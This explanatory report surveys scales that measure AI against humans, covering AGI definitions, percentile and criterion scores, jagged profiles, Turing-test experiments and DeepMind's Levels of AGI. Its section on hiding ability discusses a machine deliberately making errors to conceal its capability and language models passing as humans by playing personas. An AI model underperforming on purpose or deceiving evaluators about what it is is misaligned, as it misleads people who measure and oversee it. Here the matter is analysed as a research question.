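# Measuring AI capability against humans: the scales and their validity

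## What it means to measure AI against humans

Engineers, companies and governments often rate artificial intelligence (AI) systems by comparing them with people. A *human-referenced scale* is one whose levels or units come from what humans do or are. Examples include the share of adults a system outperforms, the hours a programmer would need for the same job, and whether a judge can tell the machine from a person. Alan Turing proposed one such scale, the imitation game, in 1950, and researchers were still publishing new ones in 2026. The scales differ in the humans and activities they are based on, and in how much one can conclude from a score.

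People commonly talk about AI using a rough scale with three levels. Narrow AI does one task or a few, such as playing chess or recognising faces. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. The definitions of AGI and superintelligence compare AI with humans explicitly. The term "narrow" does so implicitly, since a chess engine is narrow compared with a chess player, who can also read a map, hold a conversation and learn to cook. *Intelligence*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, estimates that a program such as AlphaZero outperforms every human on about 0.01% of cognitive tasks. Nobody has counted cognitive tasks, so the figure only illustrates how narrow such a program is.

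Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the middle rung, has never had one agreed definition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg independently coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, which described AGI in terms of self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve new problems, without mentioning humans. Later definitions mostly returned to comparisons with humans, but they chose different humans to compare with. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of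 a well-educated adult. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. One that only matched a well-educated adult would not outperform surgeons and tax lawyers at their own work, and one that did most paid work might still be unable to remember last week's conversation.

Researchers measure AI against humans partly because they have little else to compare it with. Hendrycks and colleagues call humans the only existing example of general intelligence. The comparison is also practical, because people want to know which human work a machine can do. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that policymakers and the public already have intuitions about what humans can and cannot do.

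### Dimension, depth and validity

To interpret a scale that measures AI against humans, readers need to know which human functions it covers, how closely a machine must match people on each, and what follows from the score.

*Dimension* is the range of functions, which can differ even between lists of the same length. Hendrycks and colleagues divide the mind into ten abilities and leave out motor skill and touch, because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors and actuators. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind also list ten, but they count motor movements among the outputs a system may produce, and they list social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) separately. A system with poor knowledge of its own limits would therefore be penalized more on the DeepMind list.

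*Depth* covers both performance and resemblance. Depth of performance is how well a system must carry out a function compared with humans, for example as well as the median adult or an expert. Depth of resemblance is how much of the human way of doing it the system must reproduce. The least demanding standard requires only the same result. Stricter ones add human behaviour with its typical errors, a human body, or the inner process by which people reach the result. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between "human-level" and "human-like". A program that solves mathematical problems correctly by methods no person uses is human-level but not human-like, while a less accurate program that hesitates and errs where people do may be human-like.

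Performance and resemblance to humans can diverge within a single test. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people items from nine AI benchmarks (standard test sets) on subjects such as irony, moral permissibility and other people's beliefs. Each item had one official answer, and participants agreed with it in 69.7% of trials on average. On a task about whether a remark is supportive, they agreed in only 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A system with a perfect score on these benchmarks would look superhuman in performance but would disagree with ordinary people about three times in ten. Burnell and colleagues measure only what a system accomplishes, not how, which is sensible for a scale of performance but leaves resemblance unmeasured.

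*Validity* is how far a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. It depends on the kind of number the scale produces, so this report describes the kinds of numbers first.

### Which humans, and what kind of number

The *reference group* is the set of people a scale compares a system with, and the *human baseline* is their measured performance on the same tasks. The choice of group matters because the median contestant in a national mathematics contest is far better at mathematics than the median adult. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions as the machine, including the same instructions and access to tools. Romero and colleagues complain that AI researchers more often use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or paid online workers.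 What counts as "human level" therefore depends on the sample and on the mix of tasks in the benchmark, which is one reason why headlines about AI overtaking humans contradict each other.

A scale can score a system in two ways. A *norm-referenced* score is a position within a population, such as a class rank or a percentile. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI is the best-known AI scale built on percentiles. A *criterion-referenced* score reflects what a task demands, regardless of who else can do it. A driving test works this way, since a candidate who can park and give way passes even if everybody else passes too. Norm-referenced scores make different abilities comparable, because the 80th percentile in memory and the 80th percentile in reasoning are both positions among people. However, they also depend on the population, so an unchanged machine loses rank if the people it is compared with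 improve. Criterion-referenced scores do not change with the population, but scores for different abilities cannot be converted into one another. Romero and colleagues give the example of short-term memory, which can be measured as a count of two-digit numbers remembered; there is no obvious way to convert that count into a level of metacognition.

Measurements also differ in what arithmetic can meaningfully be done with them. The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens published the usual classification of measurement scales in 1946, and three of its types matter here.

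- An *ordinal* scale gives only an order. Exam rank shows that the first student beat the second and the second beat the third, but the first gap may be one mark and the next one twenty.
- An *interval* scale has equal steps. On the Celsius scale, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise as going from 20 to 30. Its zero is a convention, though, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.
- A *ratio* scale has equal steps and a true zero. Kelvin starts at absolute zero, and there the same two temperatures are about 283 and 293, which makes the warmer one some 3.5% hotter.

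Percentiles are ordinal, although they look like an interval scale. If human scores follow a bell curve, the step from the 50th to the 51st percentile covers about 0.025 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), while the step from the 98th to the 99th covers about 0.27, roughly eleven times as much. A rise of ten percentile points can therefore be a small gain or a very large one. Hours of work, by contrast, form a ratio scale, since four hours are twice two hours, but a four-hour task is not necessarily twice as difficult as a two-hour task.

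### What one score implies about other abilities

Test makers usually care about something they cannot observe directly, such as reasoning ability. They call this the *construct*, and *construct validity* is the degree to which the test measures it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on benchmarks for language models, lists the kinds of evidence for construct validity. The tasks should represent all the important aspects of the construct. Scores should predict later performance, and they should correlate with scores on tests of similar things but not with scores on tests of different things.

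For human tests, the evidence that a score indicates other abilities comes from humans. Someone who can multiply two six-digit numbers in their head can evidently hold digits in memory, concentrate and follow a procedure, and can very probably also read, plan a journey and learn a card game. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and with fewer mistakes, but can do none of this. Its answer is just as correct, but we can't infer those other abilities from it.

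That inference relies on two facts about people. First, people with better verbal skills also tend to have better spatial skills, better memories and faster processing. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold*, and *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) takes it as its starting point. Second, as Chollet observes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have applied that ability to other things. A chess program, however, may play well because its programmers did the general thinking and put only the result in the machine.

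Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, push this into a case against giving machines human tests at all. They compare the practice to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm: the device may show a number, and if the number is zero, nobody concludes that the robot has died. Their formal version starts from the standard model of a test item,

X = α + λξ + ε.

Here X is the score on the item, ξ (xi) is the hidden trait, α is the item's baseline, ε is noise, and λ, the loading, is how strongly the score depends on the trait. Psychologists estimate α and λ from human answers. The test carries over to a new group only if its members have the same chances of each score as people with the same ξ, a condition called *measurement invariance*. If λ is different for machines, equal scores don't mean equal amounts of the trait. For pocket calculators, for example, a multiplication item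 would have zero loading on general ability, because every working calculator gets it right.

Sühr and colleagues note that a language model could look like an average person on a personality test without having any personality, just by giving the same answer to every item. On one widely used questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5, human averages lie between 2.89 and 3.66. Many of its items are reverse-scored, so the model's averages would also end up near the middle.

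The calculator is an extreme case, and language models are less specialized. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compared models' scores on eight benchmarks and found that all 28 pairs of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.82 on average. In a core set of five benchmarks and 19 models, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation. So a model that does well on one of these tests tends to do well on the others, much as people do. This weakens the argument from the calculator for abilities similar to those tested, but less so for other abilities. The common factor was strongest on tests of knowledge-heavy reasoning and weaker on a programming test, and correlations among written tests can't show how well a model remembers what happened last month or loads a dishwasher.

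Validity is a property of the conclusion drawn from a test, not of the test itself. Chollet grants that skill at a task is a good measure when that task is all we want done. For example, a calculator's score on multiplication is strong evidence that it can multiply.

### Even and jagged profiles

If one ability does not guarantee another, a single figure for a whole system must be interpreted carefully. AI systems often have a *jagged profile*, with some abilities far above the human level and others far below it. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) stress in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that jaggedness is relative to people. Humans are uneven too, so a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as the human baseline counts as smooth.

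Take two invented systems and three functions. The first three columns of figures are percentiles among adults, so 50 is the human median.

| System | Calculation | Visual reasoning | Long-term memory | Average | Minimum | Functions above the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 47 | 48 | 49 | 48 | 47 | 0 |
| Jagged | 99 | 41 | 4 | 48 | 4 | 1 |

The two systems have the same average score, but the even system has a much higher minimum, and the jagged system has more functions above the human median (one versus none). Which system ranks higher therefore depends on the measure used. The count of functions above the median is also sensitive to small changes in scores. Adding four points to each of the even system's scores raises its count from none to three, while its average rises only from 48 to 52.

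The disagreement comes from how far a strength may make up for a weakness, which Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, calls compensability. The average allows it fully and the minimum not at all. Between them lies a whole family of means, in which one raises each of the n scores s to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root:

M = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores weigh more, and in the limit only the lowest counts. The even system stays at 48 down to p = −1, while the jagged one drops from 48 to about 25 at p = 0 (the geometric mean, which the formula approaches there) and to about 11 at p = −1. Fourati rejects the plain average because the weakest part of a mind, like that of an engineered system, limits the whole. But Fourati also finds the means with negative p too harsh, since they reduce uneven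 but real progress to almost nothing, and so proposes a score that averages M over every p from −1 to 1. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose own total is a plain average, concede that a system with 90% overall and nothing for storing long-term memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they advise publishing the profile beside the total. The proper summary depends on what the system is for, since a firm that needs only calculation, and has staff to remember things, would be right to buy the jagged system.

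Even the tie on the average is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from averaging an ordinal scale. Morris and colleagues instead use z-scores, calculated by subtracting the human mean from the system's score and dividing by the human standard deviation. If we again assume that human scores follow bell curves, the jagged system averages about 0.12 standard deviations above the human mean and the even one 0.05 below it. The jagged system comes out ahead because the 99th percentile is much further from the middle than its rank suggests.

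Morris and colleagues measure unevenness by taking the standard deviation of a system's z-scores, after capping extreme values. This jaggedness index is about 1.7 for the invented jagged system and 0.02 for the even one. Their own example uses just two tasks, a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on the contest and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, giving an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above and 0.47 above, and the index fell to 0.91. But the human average was an average of experts only for the contest. Both models would have had higher mathematics scores if compared with ordinary adults, and so would have been more jagged.

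## Turing's imitation game and its physical versions

In the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, a human judge makes up questions on the spot and compares the machine directly with a living person. The game therefore doesn't need a fixed list of tasks or a record of how people do on each, as percentiles and z-scores do. Turing (1950) proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to deserve discussion.

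A man, a woman and an interrogator play the first version of Turing's imitation game. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and must decide which is the man and which is the woman. He or she may ask either of them anything. The answers are typed, ideally over a teleprinter, so that voices don't identify the players. The man tries to cause a wrong identification, so he may describe a woman's haircut when asked about his hair. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought honest answers were probably her best strategy. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether interrogators will decide wrongly as often as before.

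In Turing's original game, the machine's target is a man's success rate at posing as a woman, which could be well below one half. If men fooled the interrogator in 30% of games, a machine would need to do so in only 30%. Turing never estimated this rate. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that his famous figure, an average interrogator having at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes, was a forecast for about the year 2000, not the criterion for passing. Later in his paper, Turing has a man play the human part against the machine. Modern versions usually drop the guessing about sex, have both players try to persuade the judge that they are human, and count it as a pass if judges do no better than chance.

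Turing deliberately excluded physical abilities from the game to separate them from intellectual ones. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, and did not want to penalize a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Players may boast about their strength or looks, but the interrogator cannot ask for a demonstration. The game therefore tests only what typed conversation can reveal, such as whether a player can explain how to tie a shoelace, and not whether the player can tie one. Turing believed that typed conversation could cover almost every field of human endeavour, and his sample questions are about poetry, arithmetic and chess.

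### Harnad's hierarchy

In *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad treated Turing's game as one level in a series of tests, each requiring a closer resemblance to a person than the last. The series is one of the clearest scales proposed for measuring that resemblance.

| Level | What must be indistinguishable from a person | New evidence of capability |
|---|---|---|
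| t1 ("toy") | One fragment of human ability, such as chess | Skill at that fragment |
| T2 ("pen-pal") | Everything a person can do in writing | Breadth across all verbal tasks |
| T3 (robot) | Everything a person can do in the world, including T2 | Perception, movement, handling objects |
| T4 | Also the internal workings of the nervous system | None |
| T5 | Also the physical material, down to the molecules | None |

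Harnad's T2 is much harder than a party game because the machine has to keep up a correspondence with many different people, for a lifetime if need be. In Harnad's view, fooling 70% of judges in one session means nothing scientifically, because the test concerns the machine's capacity, not whether it fooled somebody once.

Harnad had two reasons for going on to T3. The first was the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument. If a computer program could pass T2 in Chinese, Searle could carry out its instructions by hand and produce the same letters. He knows no Chinese and would not understand any of them, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding. The argument does not apply to a robot, because a person can work through a program's steps but cannot take the place of cameras and limbs in the same way. The second reason was that words have to connect to things. If a pen-pal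 enclosed a photograph and asked about the blue object in it, a computer without sensors could not answer.

Harnad requires nothing beyond T3, and supports this choice with a thought experiment in which nine friends of forty years turn out to be man-made. All nine behave exactly like people, but three have nothing like a human brain inside, three have a working equivalent made of synthetic materials, and three are made of real biological molecules. Harnad asks which of them should lose their civil rights, and expects the answer to be none.

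Harnad cared about whether a machine has a mind, but his steps matter differently for measuring capability. Searle's argument does not affect capability, since letters from the Chinese room would be just as useful to their recipients whether or not anything in it understood them. The move from T2 to T3 matters a great deal because it adds physical tasks. Beyond T3, closer resemblance to humans is not evidence of more ability, because a T4 machine by definition can do nothing in the world that a T3 machine cannot. Copying the brain might still help engineers build a T3 machine.

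Researchers have tried parts of the physical step. The smallest is restoring the voice, which Turing had removed. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of systems that converse in speech, judges took the best system for a human 38% of the time in English and 37% in Chinese, and took real speakers for humans 87% and 70% of the time. The embodied Turing test goes further. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review of comparisons between brains and artificial networks, describes it as requiring AI models to interact with the physical world as skilfully as their living counterparts. It tests how well the models perform more than whether they can pass for living things, as do the scales for robots and self-driving cars discussed below under the OECD indicators.

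### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, tested recent language models in the typed game. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then chose the one that seemed human. The analysis covers 1,023 games with a median length of eight messages.

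Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, played under two different prompts. In the "no-persona" prompt, Jones and Bergen told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it background such as recent news. The "persona" prompt added instructions to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. As controls, they used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with the no-persona prompt, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were trying, since it would have won about half its games if they had been guessing at random.

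The table gives each system's win rate, the percentage of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa, persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa, no persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. This rule is lenient because a small sample makes it easier to pass. LLaMa with a persona won 49 of 108 games against undergraduates, which is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%. The outcome also depends on who judges, since LLaMa without a persona passed among Prolific workers but failed among undergraduates.

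GPT-4.5 with a persona passed more convincingly, because interrogators judged it human significantly more than 50% of the time in both groups. This is a strange way to pass a test of indistinguishability, since interrogators who choose the machine three times out of four are telling the two apart but mistaking which is human. The model had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old, while the human witnesses had no such instruction. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how humans and machines behave, and a machine can fit their idea of a human better than a real person does.

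Because five minutes is short, they repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and a fixed time of fifteen minutes. The median conversation grew to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Tripling the time therefore did not enable ordinary judges to reliably identify GPT-5 or LLaMa as the machine, though fifteen minutes is still far shorter than Harnad's lifetime-long test.

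Judges have had a small advantage in other formats. *Who are you?* describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players each chatted for two minutes with a human or a machine. They recognized the machines 60% of the time. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants tried to tell real group discussions from ones written entirely by a language model, and picked out the human discussion 61% of the time. Longer discussions did not help them significantly.

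### Hiding ability

Turing saw that his game could penalize a machine for being too good. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the player waits about 30 seconds before answering 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Later in the paper, Turing says that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes deliberately, because its accuracy would otherwise expose it. The scale therefore has a ceiling at the level of the human witness, and a machine does better by hiding any ability above that level.

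The same thing happened in Jones and Bergen's games. A witness's lack of some piece of knowledge was one of the most reliable reasons interrogators gave for judging it human. Some interrogators picked ELIZA because it seemed rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI. GPT-4o, which can write programs and explain tax law, did no better than ELIZA, and GPT-4.5 won twice as often when it was given a character to play, although the model itself was the same. The win rate therefore cannot be tracking general capability.

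Jones and Bergen defend the test by arguing that although a model may fail for superficial reasons, it cannot pass by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half of the real people it plays against. They are partly right, since a pass requires fluent, relevant answers to questions that nobody chose in advance. But a pass is evidence only of the abilities that interrogators probed, and they tested knowledge or reasoning in just 12% of games and made small talk in 61%. The results best support the narrower conclusion that these models can stand in for a stranger in a short text chat without the other person noticing, which is the relevant finding for anyone worried about fraud.

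A pass may also reflect the judges' abilities more than the machine's. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated these two possibilities in *Beyond pass or fail*. They collected answers written by people and GPT models to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding, and kept only the correct answers. Each of 3,824 participants then saw one human and one AI answer to the same question and had to say which was which. Zhao and colleagues measured their performance by *sensitivity*, which is zero for pure guessing. Among participants asked to find the human answer, sensitivity was 1.10 when the other answer came from GPT-4 and 0.27 when it came from GPT-5.

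But a simple statistical model, using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors, could still separate human answers from GPT-5's with about 92% accuracy, compared with 98% for GPT-4's. People kept relying on length, which had helped them identify GPT-4's answers but not GPT-5's. On the same task, GPT-5 as a judge had a sensitivity of 2.01, compared with 0.27 for people. The test used single written answers rather than live conversations, and the models were not told to imitate anyone, so a persona prompt might well remove some of the clues. Even so, any claim that AI text is indistinguishable from human text needs to specify who is judging. Humans are both the judges and the reference group in this test, and their judgments change as they get used to chatbots.

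### Block's lookup table and French's seagulls

Even a perfect judge might wrongly conclude that a machine that passes the test is intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block argued this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) by describing a machine that converses without thinking. A test of limited length allows only a finite number of typed conversations, so programmers could in principle write down a sensible reply to each thing an interrogator could type first, then to each thing the interrogator could type next, and so on until time runs out. The machine only looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would pass, but all the intelligence would be the programmers'. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it.

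Turing had considered a simpler relative of this machine, a recording of someone reading a sonnet, and thought that follow-up questions would expose it. Block's table also stores replies to follow-up questions. The usual objection is that the table would be too large to exist. Jones and Bergen limited messages to 300 characters, and 26 letters and a space can form about 10^429 strings of that length. Most are gibberish, but if each letter of ordinary English carries about one bit of information, roughly Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate, some 10^90 plausible opening messages remain. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Stuart Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) builds on this point to argue that any machine small enough to physically exist that passes a long enough test must be doing something more efficient than looking up answers.

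Block knew that nobody could build the table, but he thought this did not matter because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition has to cover imaginable cases too. He is right about the definition, but his objection does not undermine the test as a measurement, because judges only meet machines that somebody could build. Part of his worry still applies to language models, which may have memorized good answers to common questions. Small talk consists largely of such questions, so an interrogator who wants evidence of more than memory has to ask uncommon ones.

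Robert French argues in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that the imitation game is too hard because it tests for human intelligence rather than intelligence in general. He imagines an island where the only flying creatures are seagulls. Its philosophers decide that a thing can fly if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen, so helicopters and bats fail. In the imitation game, an interrogator could ask a sample of people beforehand how well "Flugblogs" would do as the name of a breakfast cereal, then ask the players and compare their answers. Human answers depend on countless unconscious associations that come from having a human body and growing up in a human culture, so a machine without that history would give itself away, however intelligent it was.

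Turing accepted the core of this in advance. He called the possibility that machines might think very differently from people a very strong objection, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play the game well. On this reading, passing is some evidence of thinking but failing proves little, which fits GPT-4o's tie with ELIZA. This is still a serious limitation for a scale, which should also provide information about the systems that fail.

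French's stronger claim, that a machine would need to have lived in the world as people do, has held up less well. Language models have no bodies, but they have learned from a huge amount of writing by people who do. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to spot the machine. By 2012, French himself was more open to the idea that a machine could answer such questions, writing in *Dusting Off the Turing Test* that vast records of everyday life might make this possible. But the interrogators in these experiments did not survey people in advance and compare the statistics, as French's interrogator does. The classifier of Zhao and colleagues, which comes closer to that method, still found the difference.

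### Human-like output and human-like processing

Block and French both distinguish human-likeness from capability, and engineers may want either one without the other. Ying and colleagues further divide human-likeness into human-like output and human-like processing. They connect this division with the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which separate what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out that procedure. The imitation game tests only output, and Block's table produces human-like output without any human-like processing.

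For some purposes, a model only needs to match human output. A researcher who uses a model in place of survey respondents needs it to reproduce people's answers, including their mistakes and disagreements. *Who are you?* notes that most work on models of particular individuals tests only output, by comparing the model's survey responses or choices in economic games with the person's own. People who work alongside an AI also benefit if they can predict its behavior. Matching human processing matters more to cognitive scientists, who want to explain how the mind works, and perhaps to engineers who hope that copying human methods will let machines learn from as few examples as people do. Ying and colleagues accept that forecasting the weather or predicting protein structure requires neither kind of match, and that tests at the frontier of expertise, such as research mathematics, may need other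 criteria.

Evidence about processing is harder to get. Ying and colleagues recommend looking at patterns of error and disagreement. Their example is a photograph of a dress that some people see as blue and black and others as white and gold. Nearly everyone is sure of what they see, so a model that gave each answer a 50% chance would match the population average without resembling any single person. Asking the machine how it works is unreliable. When GPT-5 acted as judge for Zhao and colleagues, it named many of the features that influenced its choices but got the direction of some of them wrong. For instance, it reported taking greater detail as a sign of AI, but when judging, it took detail as a sign of a human.

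## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems only by what they can do, regardless of their inner process. It sorts them into a grid whose rows show depth of performance and whose columns show generality, meaning whether a system performs at that depth on one task or on a wide range. All eight authors, including Shane Legg, worked at DeepMind. They revised the paper in September 2025 and renamed one of the levels.

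### Nine definitions and six principles

The DeepMind researchers started from nine earlier definitions of AGI or something close to it, and drew six principles from their strengths and weaknesses.

Three of the nine definitions of AGI are about thinking, consciousness or the brain: the Turing test, Searle's "strong AI" (a program that really has a mind), and Gubrud's comparison with the human brain. The DeepMind researchers objected that Turing tests often show how easy people are to fool, that scientists have no agreed way to detect consciousness, and that language models do well without learning as humans do. Their first principle is therefore to judge a machine by its capabilities and not its processes, which means it could count as AGI without understanding or feeling anything.

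Legg and Ben Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, but this doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Murray Shanahan asked for a system that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human. Gary Marcus asked for flexibility and reliability, and proposed five tests: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. The DeepMind researchers doubted that passing all five would be enough. AI systems have since made great progress on the last test. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) mentions hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many in the formal language of the proof checker Lean, but these are not evidence that AI can cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. DeepMind's principle on tasks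 requires metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills, and makes physical ones, such as cooking, optional.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models already were AGI because they could handle many topics, tasks and languages. The DeepMind researchers replied that a model that writes code but often gets it wrong is not general in a useful sense, so a definition must cover both generality and performance.

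The remaining two definitions are economic. OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. An advantage is that economic value is measurable, but some abilities have no clear price, and law or custom may keep a capable system out of a job. DeepMind therefore rates a system's potential rather than its deployment. For the second definition, Mustafa Suleyman proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within several months. The DeepMind researchers worried about a test that rewards only profit, but liked its use of a long, realistic task. They want tests to have *ecological validity*, meaning that the tasks resemble things people value in real life, even if they are hard to score automatically.

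The sixth principle is to describe several stages, as the levels of driving automation do, instead of a single endpoint. Rival definitions of AGI can then correspond to different stages. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition falls at the first level of AGI, those of Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman fall near the second, and OpenAI's falls near the fourth.

### The grid

| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
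|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where software passes small tasks to paid people |
| 1 Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems such as SHRDLU (1971) | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2 Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, IBM's Watson, Jigsaw's detectors of abusive comments, PaLI (questions about images), language models on some tasks | None yet |
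| 3 Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generators Imagen and Dall-E 2 | None yet |
| 4 Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5 Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero and Stockfish (chess) | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

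A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. The DeepMind researchers estimated that, as of September 2023, the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple programs but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. The models therefore counted as Emerging AGI. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the original paper, wrote that models had become superhuman in many respects but were not general enough for Competent AGI.

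The DeepMind researchers call the placements approximate, and two of them don't follow the grid's rules. A pocket calculator beats every human at arithmetic, which should make it Superhuman in the narrow column. It is placed at Level 0 because it isn't AI, a judgment about how it works rather than what it can do. Dall-E 2 is rated Expert on the grounds that its pictures are better than most people could draw, but the Expert threshold is the top tenth of people who can draw, a higher standard than "most people".

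### What a rating requires

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues call for a test that covers language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social understanding, learning and creativity, and to which testers keep adding new tasks, but they do not provide one. Until somebody settles on a list of tasks, two people can agree on everything a system does and still assign it different levels.

The DeepMind researchers leave open how many tasks count as "most". They expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, and mention 90% only as an example. They also write that passing a majority would be enough for practical purposes, and that a system fails a level if it can't adequately do things people typically can. A system that reaches the skilled median on 85 tasks out of 100 is Competent by the majority rule but not by the 90% rule. If the other 15 include remembering yesterday's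 instructions, it also fails the rule about things people typically can do. And if some tasks are compulsory, as the researchers suggest learning might be, even 99 out of 100 may not be enough.

Another choice is whether the humans may use tools. The DeepMind researchers think this depends on the task. A self-driving car should be compared with drivers who have modern safety aids, because those are the drivers it would replace. Tools can also raise the standard a machine has to meet, since an accountant performs much better with a spreadsheet than with a pencil. Genewein and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which people allowed any technology could build a superintelligence and have it do the task, so no machine could ever outperform them. A human threshold therefore needs to specify a date as well as a group of people, because the available tools change over time.

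A system's performance level also depends on how people use it. Dall-E 2 was Expert in principle, but the DeepMind researchers thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users found it too hard to write prompts that produced its best work.

### Who counts as a skilled adult

Above the Emerging level, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, these are adults who are literate and fluent in English. For law or programming, the group is much smaller, and the rating can depend on who is included in it.

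Imagine a town of 1,000 adults, 50 of whom are programmers. An AI system writes better programs than all 950 others and than 20 of the programmers. Among all adults it beats 970 out of 1,000, which puts it at the 97th percentile and makes it Expert. Among programmers it beats 20 out of 50. That is the 40th percentile, below Competent, so it drops two levels to Emerging. In general, if a share f of adults practise a skill, and a system beats everyone else plus a share q of the practitioners, the share of all adults it beats is

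P = 1 − f(1 − q).

If only 1% of adults practise a skill, P is at least 0.99. A system worse than every practitioner would still rate as Exceptional when compared with all adults.

GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, has been given three different overall ranks on the American bar exam. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) recounts that Katz and colleagues reported a result near the 90th percentile. Martinez's reanalysis put it at the 68th percentile of people who sat the exam in July and at the 45th of those who qualified as attorneys. On DeepMind's thresholds, these ranks would be Expert, Competent and Emerging. On the written parts, GPT-4 was only at the 15th percentile of attorneys. The Emerging level is also very wide, since it covers both a system slightly better than a layperson and one almost as good as the median lawyer.

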